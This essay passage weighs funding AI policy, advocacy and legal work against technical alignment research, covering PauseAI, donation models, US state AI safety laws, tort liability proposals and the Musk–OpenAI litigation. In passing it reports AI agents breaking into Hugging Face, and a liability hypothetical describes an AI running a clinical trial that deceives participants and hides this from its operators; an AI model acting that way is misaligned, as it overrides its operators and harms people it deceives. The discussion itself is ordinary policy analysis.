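sammyboiz gives two reasons why money for technical research may buy less than it appears to. Much alignment research also makes AI more capable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. And only the leading companies have the most advanced models, so people outside them can contribute less. A third reason, that companies may ignore an outsider's safeguard because of the cost, repeats the argument of 2022.

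These reasons are relevant because they concern what research money achieves, but they apply to some projects much more than others. Research that makes models better at following instructions also makes them more useful, while protecting model weights from theft hardly does. FAR.AI found Gemini's weakness from outside Google. The post doesn't estimate how much either problem reduces the value of research, so it can't establish a general ranking.

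It also recommends a different kind of policy from the one in the 2022 argument. sammyboiz wants donors and volunteers to support PauseAI, which campaigns for an international moratorium on the most capable general-purpose models. If nobody has found a safety method that works, a law that makes companies use one is worthless, while a law that delays dangerous AI is worth most. Pessimism about technical research is therefore a reason to fund campaigns for delay and to expect less from laws that would require its results.

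Dickens followed this reasoning in his 2024 analysis of how to give away $40,000. He had once been more pessimistic about policy than about technical research, but by November 2024 he was 80 percent confident that policy was more promising. He didn't think researchers were on course to solve alignment in time, and the support for SB 1047 suggested more political will than he had expected. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 each to PauseAI Global and a small project that tests messages about AI risk.

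Dickens also built a rough model that compares donating to voting. A single vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. Similarly, a donation to alignment research makes the difference only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs. His median guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion, but he was very unsure of both figures, so a donation still had some chance of being decisive. In the model, policy was about three times as cost-effective as technical research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, it was more than 1,000 times as cost-effective. Research was more cost-effective than policy if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention was close to 50 percent.

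A simplified version with invented figures for the uncertainty shows why the results vary so much. In Dickens's guess, the cost is 100 times the spending. Suppose the uncertainty about this ratio follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one factor of ten. Spending then has about a 2.3 percent chance of being enough, and 10 percent more money raises that to about 2.5 percent. If the median cost were equal to the spending, the same increase would raise the chance from 50 to about 51.7 percent, a gain roughly seven times as large. If the standard deviation were half as large, the gain in the second case would be about 2,500 times the gain in the first. A donor's answer can therefore depend mostly on how unsure they are about the cost and the spending, neither of which is known.

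Dickens disclosed that he had chosen policy before he built the model, and that he would have changed the model if it had disagreed with him. He also wrote that he had no expertise in AI, so the threefold advantage is best read as a summary of his beliefs. The comparison with voting is more useful because it shows that technical research deserves the next dollar when companies won't solve the problem anyway and a likely budget could be enough to solve it.

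*Stop donating to AI safety research* relies more on the idea that research already has plenty of money than on pessimism about research. It notes that FAR.AI raised more than $30 million from several funders and that MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving, and it claims that grantmakers are struggling to spend what they have. If that is true, extra research money will go to weaker projects.

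The author's evidence about policy grants is less reliable. The post counts only three policy grants among the 158 grants that Coefficient's main AI fund appeared to have made in 2025, but a commenter named five more, each worth over $1 million, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The author admitted that searching for the word "policy" hadn't been a robust method, but replied that all five recipients were charities, which can lobby only within limits. The correction therefore weakens the claim that policy work in general was severely short of money more than it weakens the claim about lobbying groups.

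The author also notes that some donors lose no tax deduction by switching from a charity to a 501(c)(4) group. A donor with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 to a charity in 2026 gets no federal deduction, because the first 0.5 percent of income given to charity is no longer deductible. For donors who do give up a deduction, the loss matters little if the ratio is 39 or even 5.7, but it could be decisive if the true ratio is close to one.

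### Replies in favour of technical research

One forum contributor argued that policy work can have a large impact only if technical researchers eventually solve the problem, and that it would be a mistake to put a large share of the field's effort elsewhere. Another replied that this assumes a particular view of the risk, and that policy could also affect how AI capabilities are distributed around the world. Policy can also buy time, but a pause without progress on safety only postpones the danger, so even the case for a moratorium depends on some technical work.

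A commenter on *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* disputed the pessimism about alignment. The language models of 2024 could reason, pursue goals when asked and explain what it would mean to be shut down. Yet they generally followed instructions and didn't resist being shut down, contrary to what older theories seemed to predict. The commenter concluded that alignment was proving much easier than people had expected around 2015. The commenter was judging the models of 2024, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later were plainly not doing what OpenAI intended.

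The optimistic view does not clearly favour funding research either. Another participant pointed out that if alignment is easy, it needs less work, which would again leave governance ahead. The commenter accepted that governance could still rank first but thought its content should depend on how hard alignment is. Policy should concentrate on misuse and on preventing AI from making a catastrophic war more likely if alignment is easy, and on being able to delay AI if it is hard.

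A stronger reply, from a reader of Dickens's analysis, is that political campaigns could lead companies to do less safety research. The most important decision might be whether a company assigns 10 or 20 percent of its AI systems to alignment research when AI is improving fastest. Executives may choose 10 percent if they associate safety with their political enemies. The reader doubted that even five bills like SB 1047 would be worth that loss.

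Dickens responded that this depends on several strong assumptions, including that alignment is basically easy and that the people who run AI companies are open to persuasion. But he conceded that the comment had made him less certain. The reader still supported activism that achieves a lot relative to the goodwill it loses, and was most optimistic about preparing for a later pause, when a company could switch its AI systems from improving AI to alignment research. The objection applies to campaigns that antagonise companies, not to paying a lawyer to study liability.

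Differences between individual projects may also matter more than differences between fields. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* guessed that two technical researchers who fit the same flattering description could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more, far larger than the 39 in the illustration. The commenter also estimated that adding one participant to a MATS cohort costs roughly $20,000 to $25,000, so a well-funded field can still offer cheap opportunities. These are one person's guesses, and the variation helps only funders who can recognise the best people in advance. The commenter also wanted a fairer comparison with policy candidates of similar experience. Until someone makes one, a donor who knows of an excellent project in either field has good reason to fund it, whichever field is more neglected.

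## Whether there are proposals and people worth funding

That advice helps only if excellent policy projects exist. Some grantmakers have doubted that they do, and have argued that law and policy work lacks something other than money. They make three claims: nobody knows which policies would help, too few people can do the work, and policy work rarely achieves anything. A funder can respond to the first by paying for research and to the second by paying for training. Only the third is a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

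### Does anyone know what to ask for?

In the winter of 2020–21, Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser described the difficulty as "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder often can't tell whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm. The $1 million grant described earlier had a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieved nothing. In Muehlhauser's variant, it also has a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm. This lowers its expected value from 40 units to 20, or from one unit per $25,000 to one per $50,000. The grant may now miss the funding bar, although a large benefit is still twice as likely as a large harm. Muehlhauser encountered sign uncertainty more often in governance grants than in grants for technical alignment work.

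The example also helps explain why he put so much money into research. A study that identified the harmful grants in advance would bring the expected value back to 40 units, so it would be worth up to 20 units, as much as the grant itself. No real study is that reliable, but even a partial answer could be valuable.

Muehlhauser was no more optimistic a few months later. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported spending hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and finding that they agreed on very little, including whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years before.

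Muehlhauser had not known earlier which goals to pursue, but by April 2023 he had some to propose. His *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) lists measures that he guessed would reduce existential risk, including licences for developing the most capable models and for assembling large clusters of advanced chips, safety tests with an independent auditor, compulsory incident reports, clearer liability for harm, and ways to shut down large training runs in an emergency. He cautioned that none had received enough scrutiny, that any could turn out to do more harm than good, and that, as far as he knew, none was detailed enough to implement immediately. In the call for proposals that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving still described the policies on its reading lists as typically needing more development and debate.

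Asya Bergal, who then headed the Long-Term Future Fund, expressed a similar doubt in 2022 when she replied to Hilton's *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022). Hilton had complained that the fund almost never supported new policy projects. Bergal answered that it regularly paid for policy research but had made only about three grants in the previous year for work that involved contact with policymakers. She worried about the harm such projects could do. She also thought many of the rejected projects had little potential benefit, because the field lacked good, concrete requests to make of policymakers on AI.

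Sam Hilton, who had run the staff of a parliamentary group in London, replied that he had never been short of low-risk policies to ask for, and pointed to a database of more than 250 proposals for reducing existential risks. His examples for AI were that governments should be cautious about military uses and have incentives to hire competent staff who take risk seriously. A later project gathered 443 ideas for AI policy alone, and by July 2023 someone had compiled a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*.

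Bergal doubted the quality of the proposals, which these numbers don't measure. Hilton didn't really disagree with her about AI. He thought AI policy in Britain had only a minimal chance of reducing existential risk, because politicians were then unwilling to consider the subject. He expected more from biosecurity and from better management of national risks in general.

The executive director of the advocacy group CAIP gave a stronger reply in 2025, arguing that Muehlhauser's tentative stance was out of date. The director defended a few specific policies based on the idea that a developer should have to consult someone with a reason to object before releasing a billion-dollar model. That person could be an auditor, an insurer, a regulator, a lawyer worried about liability, or a safety researcher with legal whistleblower protections. The director argued that a second opinion should improve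 executives' decisions because they bear only a small part of any harm.

The director put the cost of CAIP's preferred rules at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. If preventing a death is valued at $1 million, a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. On these figures, the rules would be worth their cost if they reduced the yearly probability of a catastrophe of that size by slightly more than one in a million.

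This argument therefore depends much less on the cost of compliance than on whether a rule raises or lowers the yearly probability. A rule that raised it by two in a million would do more damage than the entire cost of compliance. Because the calculation doesn't settle Muehlhauser's original question, the director had to consider how regulation might backfire. The director argued that companies were unlikely to move abroad, since they already pay heavily to stay in Silicon Valley and their engineers wouldn't want to take their families to China. Small competitors wouldn't go under, because anyone who can spend $1 billion on training a model can spend $1 million on an audit. Legal thresholds based on computing power would go out of date, but CAIP's model bill created an office to revise them.

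These replies work well for audits and whistleblower protection, which cost little and leave the developer free to go ahead. They are less convincing for licences, because an official who can block projects may block the wrong one, and a company facing a long delay has more reason to relocate. The director was also appealing for money for advocacy groups, including CAIP. Even so, funders who still think nobody knows what policies to ask for now have to explain their objection to audits.

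### Which proposals have become law

Some of these ideas have become law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed later that year. Both laws require large developers to disclose information about their safeguards and to report safety incidents, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

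Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Its rules on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers are similar to those in the other two states, and it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It applies to developers of these models who earn more than $500 million a year (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois).

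The laws are much milder than the proposals on Muehlhauser's list. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety standards, so a company with weak standards could pass. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so it gives injured people no new right to sue. None of the laws include licences for developing models, tracking of chips or emergency shutdown of training runs. The Illinois audits don't start until January 2028, so nobody can yet know whether they make models safer.

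Still, these laws change the first part of the objection. An advocate in another state can now give a legislator a bill, versions of which three governors have signed. Uncertainty about licences or a moratorium is still a good reason to pay for research on them, but it does little to justify turning down a group that wants to spread or strengthen audit laws.

### Are there enough people to do the work?

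In 2021, Muehlhauser thought the shortage of people was as serious as the shortage of goals. He was looking for longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. He multiplied an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists by the 40 percent who ranked the long-term future first in a 2019 survey, and rounded the result, 2,600, to "a few thousand". Far fewer had the skills or the interest to work on AI governance. As far as he knew, most of his governance grants had supported people who weren't longtermists.

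The two shortages made each other worse. Muehlhauser could have paid anyone competent to pursue a clear goal, whatever their philosophy, but he lacked one, so he needed people who shared his reasons and could work out the goal for themselves. This is less of an obstacle in 2026, because people can draft or promote an audit law without caring about the far future. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists labour and civil society groups alongside AI safety groups among the supporters of SB 53.

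CAIP's director argued that money can create much of the missing talent. CAIP took all of 2024 to hire a team of ten. Its budget was small and uncertain, so the director hired one or two people at a time and did the first phone interviews personally. A professional recruiter would have charged about 20 percent of each hire's salary, or $30,000 for a job paying $150,000. Experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages also hesitate to join a group whose grant runs out in six or twelve months. The director therefore wanted funders to commit money for several years and to pay for courses in advocacy and management.

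Technology companies have had no trouble hiring lobbyists. By the director's count, Amazon had 126 federal lobbyists in 2024, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18. People who know how to lobby clearly exist, and they take jobs that offer a secure salary. A commenter noted that in 2024 several lobbyists at a single firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and warned that hired lobbyists serve many clients and are unlikely to be committed to AI safety. A group can hire them for their contacts and knowledge of Congress, but it still needs someone on its own staff who can tell which amendment would make a bill ineffective.

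Hilton's group in London is a clear case of a lack of money causing a lack of people. He cut his work there to one day a week in early 2021, after failing to raise enough to expand and getting another job offer. His colleague Caroline Baylon later ran the group alone. When a family emergency took her to the United States in early 2024, the group had no steady funding to hire a replacement, and it lost its registration that March. It didn't resume events until November 2025. The case also shows that staff aren't interchangeable. Under Baylon the group turned towards defence and Ukraine, and Hilton later thought effective altruist donors might for a while have paid for work that didn't match their interests.

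These two small organisations don't show how many good candidates are available in 2026. Useful evidence would include the number of qualified applicants per vacancy and how often candidates turn down offers because of pay or job insecurity. The bottleneck is mostly money if advocacy groups receive dozens of strong applications for each job, but not if well-paid, secure posts stay empty for months.

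Training also takes time. In 2021, Muehlhauser advised people to spend years building credibility in government or industry so that they would be in position for the most important decisions. He guessed that those decisions would probably begin between 2025 and 2060. A donor who expects them to begin soon will get more from funding courses that teach experienced political staff about AI than from funding long apprenticeships for students. Coefficient Giving's call offered money for both kinds of training.

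Grantmakers are scarce too. In 2026 Coefficient Giving moved staff away from its open call so they could look for important gaps themselves, although it expected to give more to AI governance that year. The call had generally discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims and asked for a record of good work before giving unrestricted support. These are sensible ways to avoid bad grants, but they make it hard for new advocacy groups to build the record funders want.

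### What has policy work achieved?

Oliver Habryka, another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in 2022 that he didn't think there had really been any policy successes for the long-term future. He had seen failed attempts to place clever people in government, and many people in government had told him they found it hard to think clearly there. He asked applicants how they would overcome such obstacles. He asked alignment researchers similar questions, but he was more hopeful that some of their work would succeed.

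Hilton's counterexample was his own group, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Such groups bring together members of the UK Parliament interested in a subject. They have no formal powers, and charities or companies often pay for their staff. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, claimed one key policy win for roughly every £35,000 spent. The group cost £38,000 in its first 15 months with paid staff and £63,500 in the next 13. It claimed three changes in that time, at about £34,000 each: a House of Lords committee on risk planning, a government commitment to review how it assesses national risks, and Scottish plans for a Future Generations Commissioner.

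The employees were judging their own work, but with unusual care. They gave each change an "attribution" score, the group's share of the work outsiders did to bring it about, and a "counterfactual" score, the probability that it wouldn't have happened without the group. They also warned that such good results might not last. Four years later, Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2025), reassessed the changes in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* and lowered several of the scores.

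| Policy change | Impact, 2021 → 2025 | Attribution, 2021 → 2025 | Counterfactual, 2021 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK review of risk assessment (the 2025 scores also cover the Lords committee) | High → medium | 85% → 50% | 67% → 67% |
| Scottish plans for a commissioner | Medium → low | 95% → 45% | 95% → 95% |

The £63,500 bought 1.8 changes at about £35,000 each by the 2021 attribution scores, but 0.95 at about £67,000 each by the 2025 scores. A donor should care more about the counterfactual scores, which didn't fall. But a 95 percent counterfactual score matters little when the change has hardly happened, and by December 2025 Hilton thought Scotland was somewhat unlikely to create a commissioner. Without Scotland, the group spent £63,500 for a 67 percent chance of having caused the risk review, or about £95,000 per review.

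That is still cheap if the review made Britain noticeably safer. Hilton found that the government's published list of national risks had become more detailed and now looked at some risks over five years instead of two. It still left out AI and other low-probability catastrophes, though other government documents discussed AI. Spending rules hadn't changed. The real cost was also probably higher, because the staff worked for less than they could have earned elsewhere and additional money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research paper that seems to have prompted the review.

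A policy change also isn't a benefit merely because an advocate wanted it. The group spent about a quarter of its staff time in 2020–21 on a campaign for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* argued that the bill could significantly damage welfare if it passed as drafted. If so, it was fortunate that the campaign did not succeed at Westminster.

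CAIP's director also gave Habryka a more general answer, that campaigning can be worthwhile even when a particular campaign fails. In the summer of 2001 Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights, until the attacks of September 11 took over its agenda. Its supporters lost their money through bad luck, and the director thought they had been right to spend it. This is reasonable, but a funder needs some successes to estimate how often campaigns succeed, and in AI policy the state laws are the best candidates.

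### Who deserves the credit for the state laws?

Nonprofits had a visible part in SB 53. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors, meaning that they officially backed the bill. On the day of the signing, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) credited a "multi-year campaign" led by the sponsors and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* described Encode as a primary driver of the coalition of more than 20 groups that urged Newsom to sign.

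Others could claim credit too. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group of AI experts, and the new bill followed its recommendations, as Economic Security Project (2025) acknowledged. Encode AI (2025) traced the July 2025 amendments to that group. Anthropic supported the bill, and Meta called the law a positive step. Late amendments had also made the bill easier for companies to accept. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers keep risk assessments of models used internally out of public view.

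This history has several possible explanations. Wiener and the working group might have produced much the same law without the sponsors, or the sponsors may have kept the bill from failing and prevented deeper cuts. The failed campaign for SB 1047 may even deserve a large share of the credit, since the veto led to the working group, which led to SB 53. An evaluator who counted only the bills that passed would give that campaign no credit.

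In Illinois, the companies' role is even harder to separate from the nonprofits'. The Secure AI Project supported SB 315, but OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had said that the company's policy now centered on passing a series of similar state laws, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. *The U.S.'s Biggest State by Population and Economy Passed Four AI Transparency* reported that he had opposed California's approach a year earlier. Advocates may have changed OpenAI's position by making some regulation look inevitable, or the company may have decided that mild, similar laws suited it better than strict or conflicting ones. If OpenAI would have backed such a law anyway, the nonprofits' contribution may be limited to the audits. Some of the credit for the Illinois bill also belongs to the people who worked on the earlier California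 and New York laws, because its drafters borrowed heavily from them.

Even with all the facts, dividing the credit for a law would be difficult. Hilton gives the example of ten organisations that each take a step without which a change would fail, so each can truthfully claim 100 percent of the counterfactual impact. If each organisation had a different donor, all ten donors could believe that their money had secured the law, and adding up their claims would count it ten times. Attribution scores avoid this because they must add up to 100 percent, but how to divide the credit is a matter of judgement.

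The cost of a law also depends on how likely it was to pass without the spending, which nobody observes. Suppose a group of nonprofits spends $3 million and raises a bill's chance of passing from 40 to 70 percent. The cost per additional expected law is $10 million. If the chance would have been 65 percent without them, the cost is $60 million. The bill has the same 70 percent chance of passing in both cases, so neither its passage nor the nonprofits' press release would show a funder which figure is right.

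Some kinds of evidence would help show how much the nonprofits influenced legislation. Dated drafts can show whether a group's wording entered a bill and stayed in it. The Illinois audit requirement is a good case to check, since the drafters couldn't have copied it from the California or New York law. Legislators' aides can say who brought them an idea, and lobbyists on the losing side are particularly good witnesses because they have no reason to exaggerate the winners' influence. Comparing states where the nonprofits were active with similar states where they weren't would also help, although groups choose states where they expect to win, which biases the comparison. The best evidence would be forecasts, recorded before a campaign began, of the bill's chances with and without the campaign.

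A donor also needs to know what a group would have done without the grant, and whether the law changed anything after it passed. Legislative analyses don't answer the first question, because they name a bill's sponsors but not the sponsors' funders. On the second, Hilton wants funders to insist that policy organisations check their results after five and ten years. For Illinois, a first check could come soon after the audits begin in 2028, when it should be possible to see whether an auditor's findings have led any company to delay or alter a model.

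## Funding legal research and lawsuits

The effect of an audit law depends partly on its wording and on how courts read it. Policy generalists ask what a rule should achieve, and lawyers also ask who can enforce it, what that person has to prove, and whether a company could persuade a judge to strike it down. Donors to legal work therefore pay for draft clauses, comments on official proposals, court briefs, and articles about how judges should treat a new kind of case. A lawyer can write some of these in a week, but others take years to have any effect.

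### The Institute for Law & AI

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) grew out of effective altruism. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* traces the idea to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in about 2018. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* begins its account in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at the school. They launched the Legal Priorities Project to find the areas where legal research would matter most. Its researchers studied subjects including pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions, then decided that AI was the most important and dropped the rest.

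The Future Fund had given the project almost $1.2 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had contributed more than $260,000, and EA Funds more than $130,000. About three-quarters of this money came from the Future Fund, whose backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt four months later. Relying so heavily on one funder is a serious risk for an organisation that plans its research years ahead. Open Philanthropy has also recommended $75,000 for the project's summer fellowship in law and AI. Founders Pledge recommends LawAI to donors and thinks it could use considerably more money to meet the demand for its work.

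LawAI now has one team for American law, one for EU law, and a third, Legal Frontiers, for foundational research. It claims to have "significantly shaped" how the EU is implementing its AI Act. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (April 2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's US policy work, commented on a draft by the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 later followed. The draft suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold replied that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer pays only what its customer owes, so a company that owes nothing has little reason to buy cover. A legislature can use this kind of correction immediately, though Weil and Arnold were giving their own opinions, not LawAI's.

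LawAI's research director, Cullen O'Keefe, and colleagues have developed a more ambitious idea, "law-following AI". They want developers to design AI agents that obey the law as a person would have to. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests a use for this idea in court. If an AI agent does something that would be a serious crime or civil wrong for a human, the judge could treat it as a malfunction. The victim could then put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would help people who can't find an expert witness, since many experts used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. It is still only a professor's suggestion, and a judge would have to adopt it.

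### How liability could change a developer's choices

Tort law lets people claim compensation for injuries. Under a negligence rule, the victim usually has to show that the AI developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the victim only has to show that the developer's system caused the harm. Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a fellow of LawAI, favours strict liability. He argues that developers currently impose risks on outsiders without paying for them, and that a negligence rule would only push them to adopt well-established safety practices. He thinks that having to pay for all the harm would also give them a reason to invent better ones.

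However, a company can't pay more than it owns. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could cause $200 billion in damage, and who can choose between three safety programmes. In the table, the developer's expected cost under strict liability is the price of the programme plus the chance of the damage multiplied by $5 billion. Society's expected cost is calculated the same way, but with $200 billion.

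| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100M | $4B |
| Basic | $10M | 1% | $60M | $2.01B |
| Advanced | $50M | 0.5% | $75M | $1.05B |
| Comprehensive | $200M | 0.1% | $205M | $400M |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive here, because a careful developer may escape liability altogether. On his figures, this works if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing instead of facing an expected cost of $60 million. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, a purely self-interested developer would do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy.

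In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes to deal with uninsurable catastrophes by making companies pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its operators. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the 100 participants each receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

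The $2 billion award matches the risk only if a near miss is certain to happen and reach a court. Suppose the system had the same 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but only a 10 percent chance of leading to a lawsuit like this one. The developer could then expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for creating a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which might be more than the company could pay. Weil accepts that his plan works badly if near misses are unlikely. In response to a related worry from Forum readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, he agreed that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones.

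American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct and hesitate to award a large multiple of the actual harm. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that juries would be guessing at the probabilities. A jury that estimated a probability of 0.1 percent instead of 0.2 percent would halve the award. Trout suspects that companies might consider good lawyers a better investment than safety. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

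Weil and Trout both propose measures that would take effect before an accident. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, so that a company couldn't release a model unless it found an insurer or had enough capital to cover itself. Trout would have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, to cover at least the risks that are too large for private insurers. The fee would be based on a survey of experts about the risks. Respondents would earn money for answers that turned out to be more common than the other respondents had predicted. This method is meant to reward honesty, but Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing.

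More broadly, the critics argue that liability shouldn't be the main way to govern AI. Weil was answering *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which in his account treated tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Later in 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, but by 2026 he thought it urgent because dangerous capabilities were emerging. He also worries that liability discourages companies from investigating their own models, since the results could help someone sue them. A company that already faces a ruinous judgment might take greater risks to try to earn enough to survive.

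Ramakrishnan's case for regulation is convincing for the largest risks, because a regulator can act while the developer is still solvent. Liability is more useful for harms the developer can afford to pay for, but research on liability can still help with larger harms if it leads to workable insurance rules.

### Taking OpenAI to court

Donors can also fund participation in someone else's lawsuit. When Elon Musk sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, Encode filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone outside the case. In its request to file the brief, Encode (2024) argued that the board of OpenAI's charity had made binding commitments to develop AI safely for the public, and that removing the charity's control would undermine them. Encode asked the court to block the conversion.

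The court accepted this brief and one from Delaware's attorney general, but later refused one from former OpenAI employees because it didn't find the brief helpful, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the conversion, ruling that Musk hadn't shown he was likely to win. She offered an early trial "given the public interest at stake", Fortune's *Judge denies Elon Musk request* (2025) reported. Encode had also stressed the public interest, but Fortune's article doesn't show that Encode's brief changed the outcome.

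The trial began in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court had also been asked whether Musk's early dealings with OpenAI's founders created a charitable trust that they later broke (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026), but the verdict did not settle this. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purpose.

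OpenAI had completed its restructuring in October 2025. Its charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls the new company, so the change was less drastic than the one Encode had asked the court to stop. However, the two boards share all but one member, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. The foundation's first large round of grants gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, about 0.03 percent of the value of its stake in the company, based on figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

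Encode's brief may have helped preserve the charity's formal control, but others were pressing OpenAI at the same time, including Delaware's attorney general and the San Francisco Foundation, which led a petition to California's attorney general. Attorneys general can enforce a charity's duties, whereas an outside nonprofit usually has no right to sue over them. A brief is much cheaper than a lawsuit, but its sponsor has no control over the case, so Encode could do nothing about Musk's delay in suing.

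### The subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The recipients included Encode and the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. Johnston's roommate found a man at their door with the papers one evening in August, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

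OpenAI suspected that its competitors were behind some of the criticism. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI's Jason Kwon argued that Encode had made itself part of the case by siding with Musk, so the company was entitled to look for conflicts of interest. Asking about conflicts of interest is reasonable when a group has filed a brief. The demand for Johnston's communications with journalists, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, is harder to justify. Johnston said his organisation had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

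In August 2025, a magistrate judge restricted OpenAI's search for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company. The ruling did not concern the nonprofits' finances (Koenig 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

The subpoenas caused harm whatever OpenAI intended. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports Johnston as saying that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of news reports about its subpoena. A large organisation can pass a subpoena to its lawyers, but a one-person group may have to stop its other work to answer it. Anyone who funds a critic of a large AI company should include money for legal defence in the grant. A court case can also lead to demands for the names of donors who want to stay anonymous.

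### Does law need decades of preparation?

The 2022 essay's argument that legal work must start decades early fits some of this work much better than the rest. Academic law is slow. Weil spent about six months on his main liability paper and circulated it in January 2024, but the law review that accepted it won't publish it until 2027. Musk's dispute took more than two years to reach a verdict, and the verdict did not address the main question.

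Slowness matters more if AI becomes dangerous soon. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a catastrophe will happen, if it hasn't already. A statute that takes three years to pass has a 73 percent chance of being in force in time, while a legal doctrine that takes 15 years to develop has a 21 percent chance. If the two would be equally useful, the statute is worth about 3.5 times as much. If the annual chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, those chances rise to 94 and 74 percent, and the statute is worth only about 1.3 times as much.

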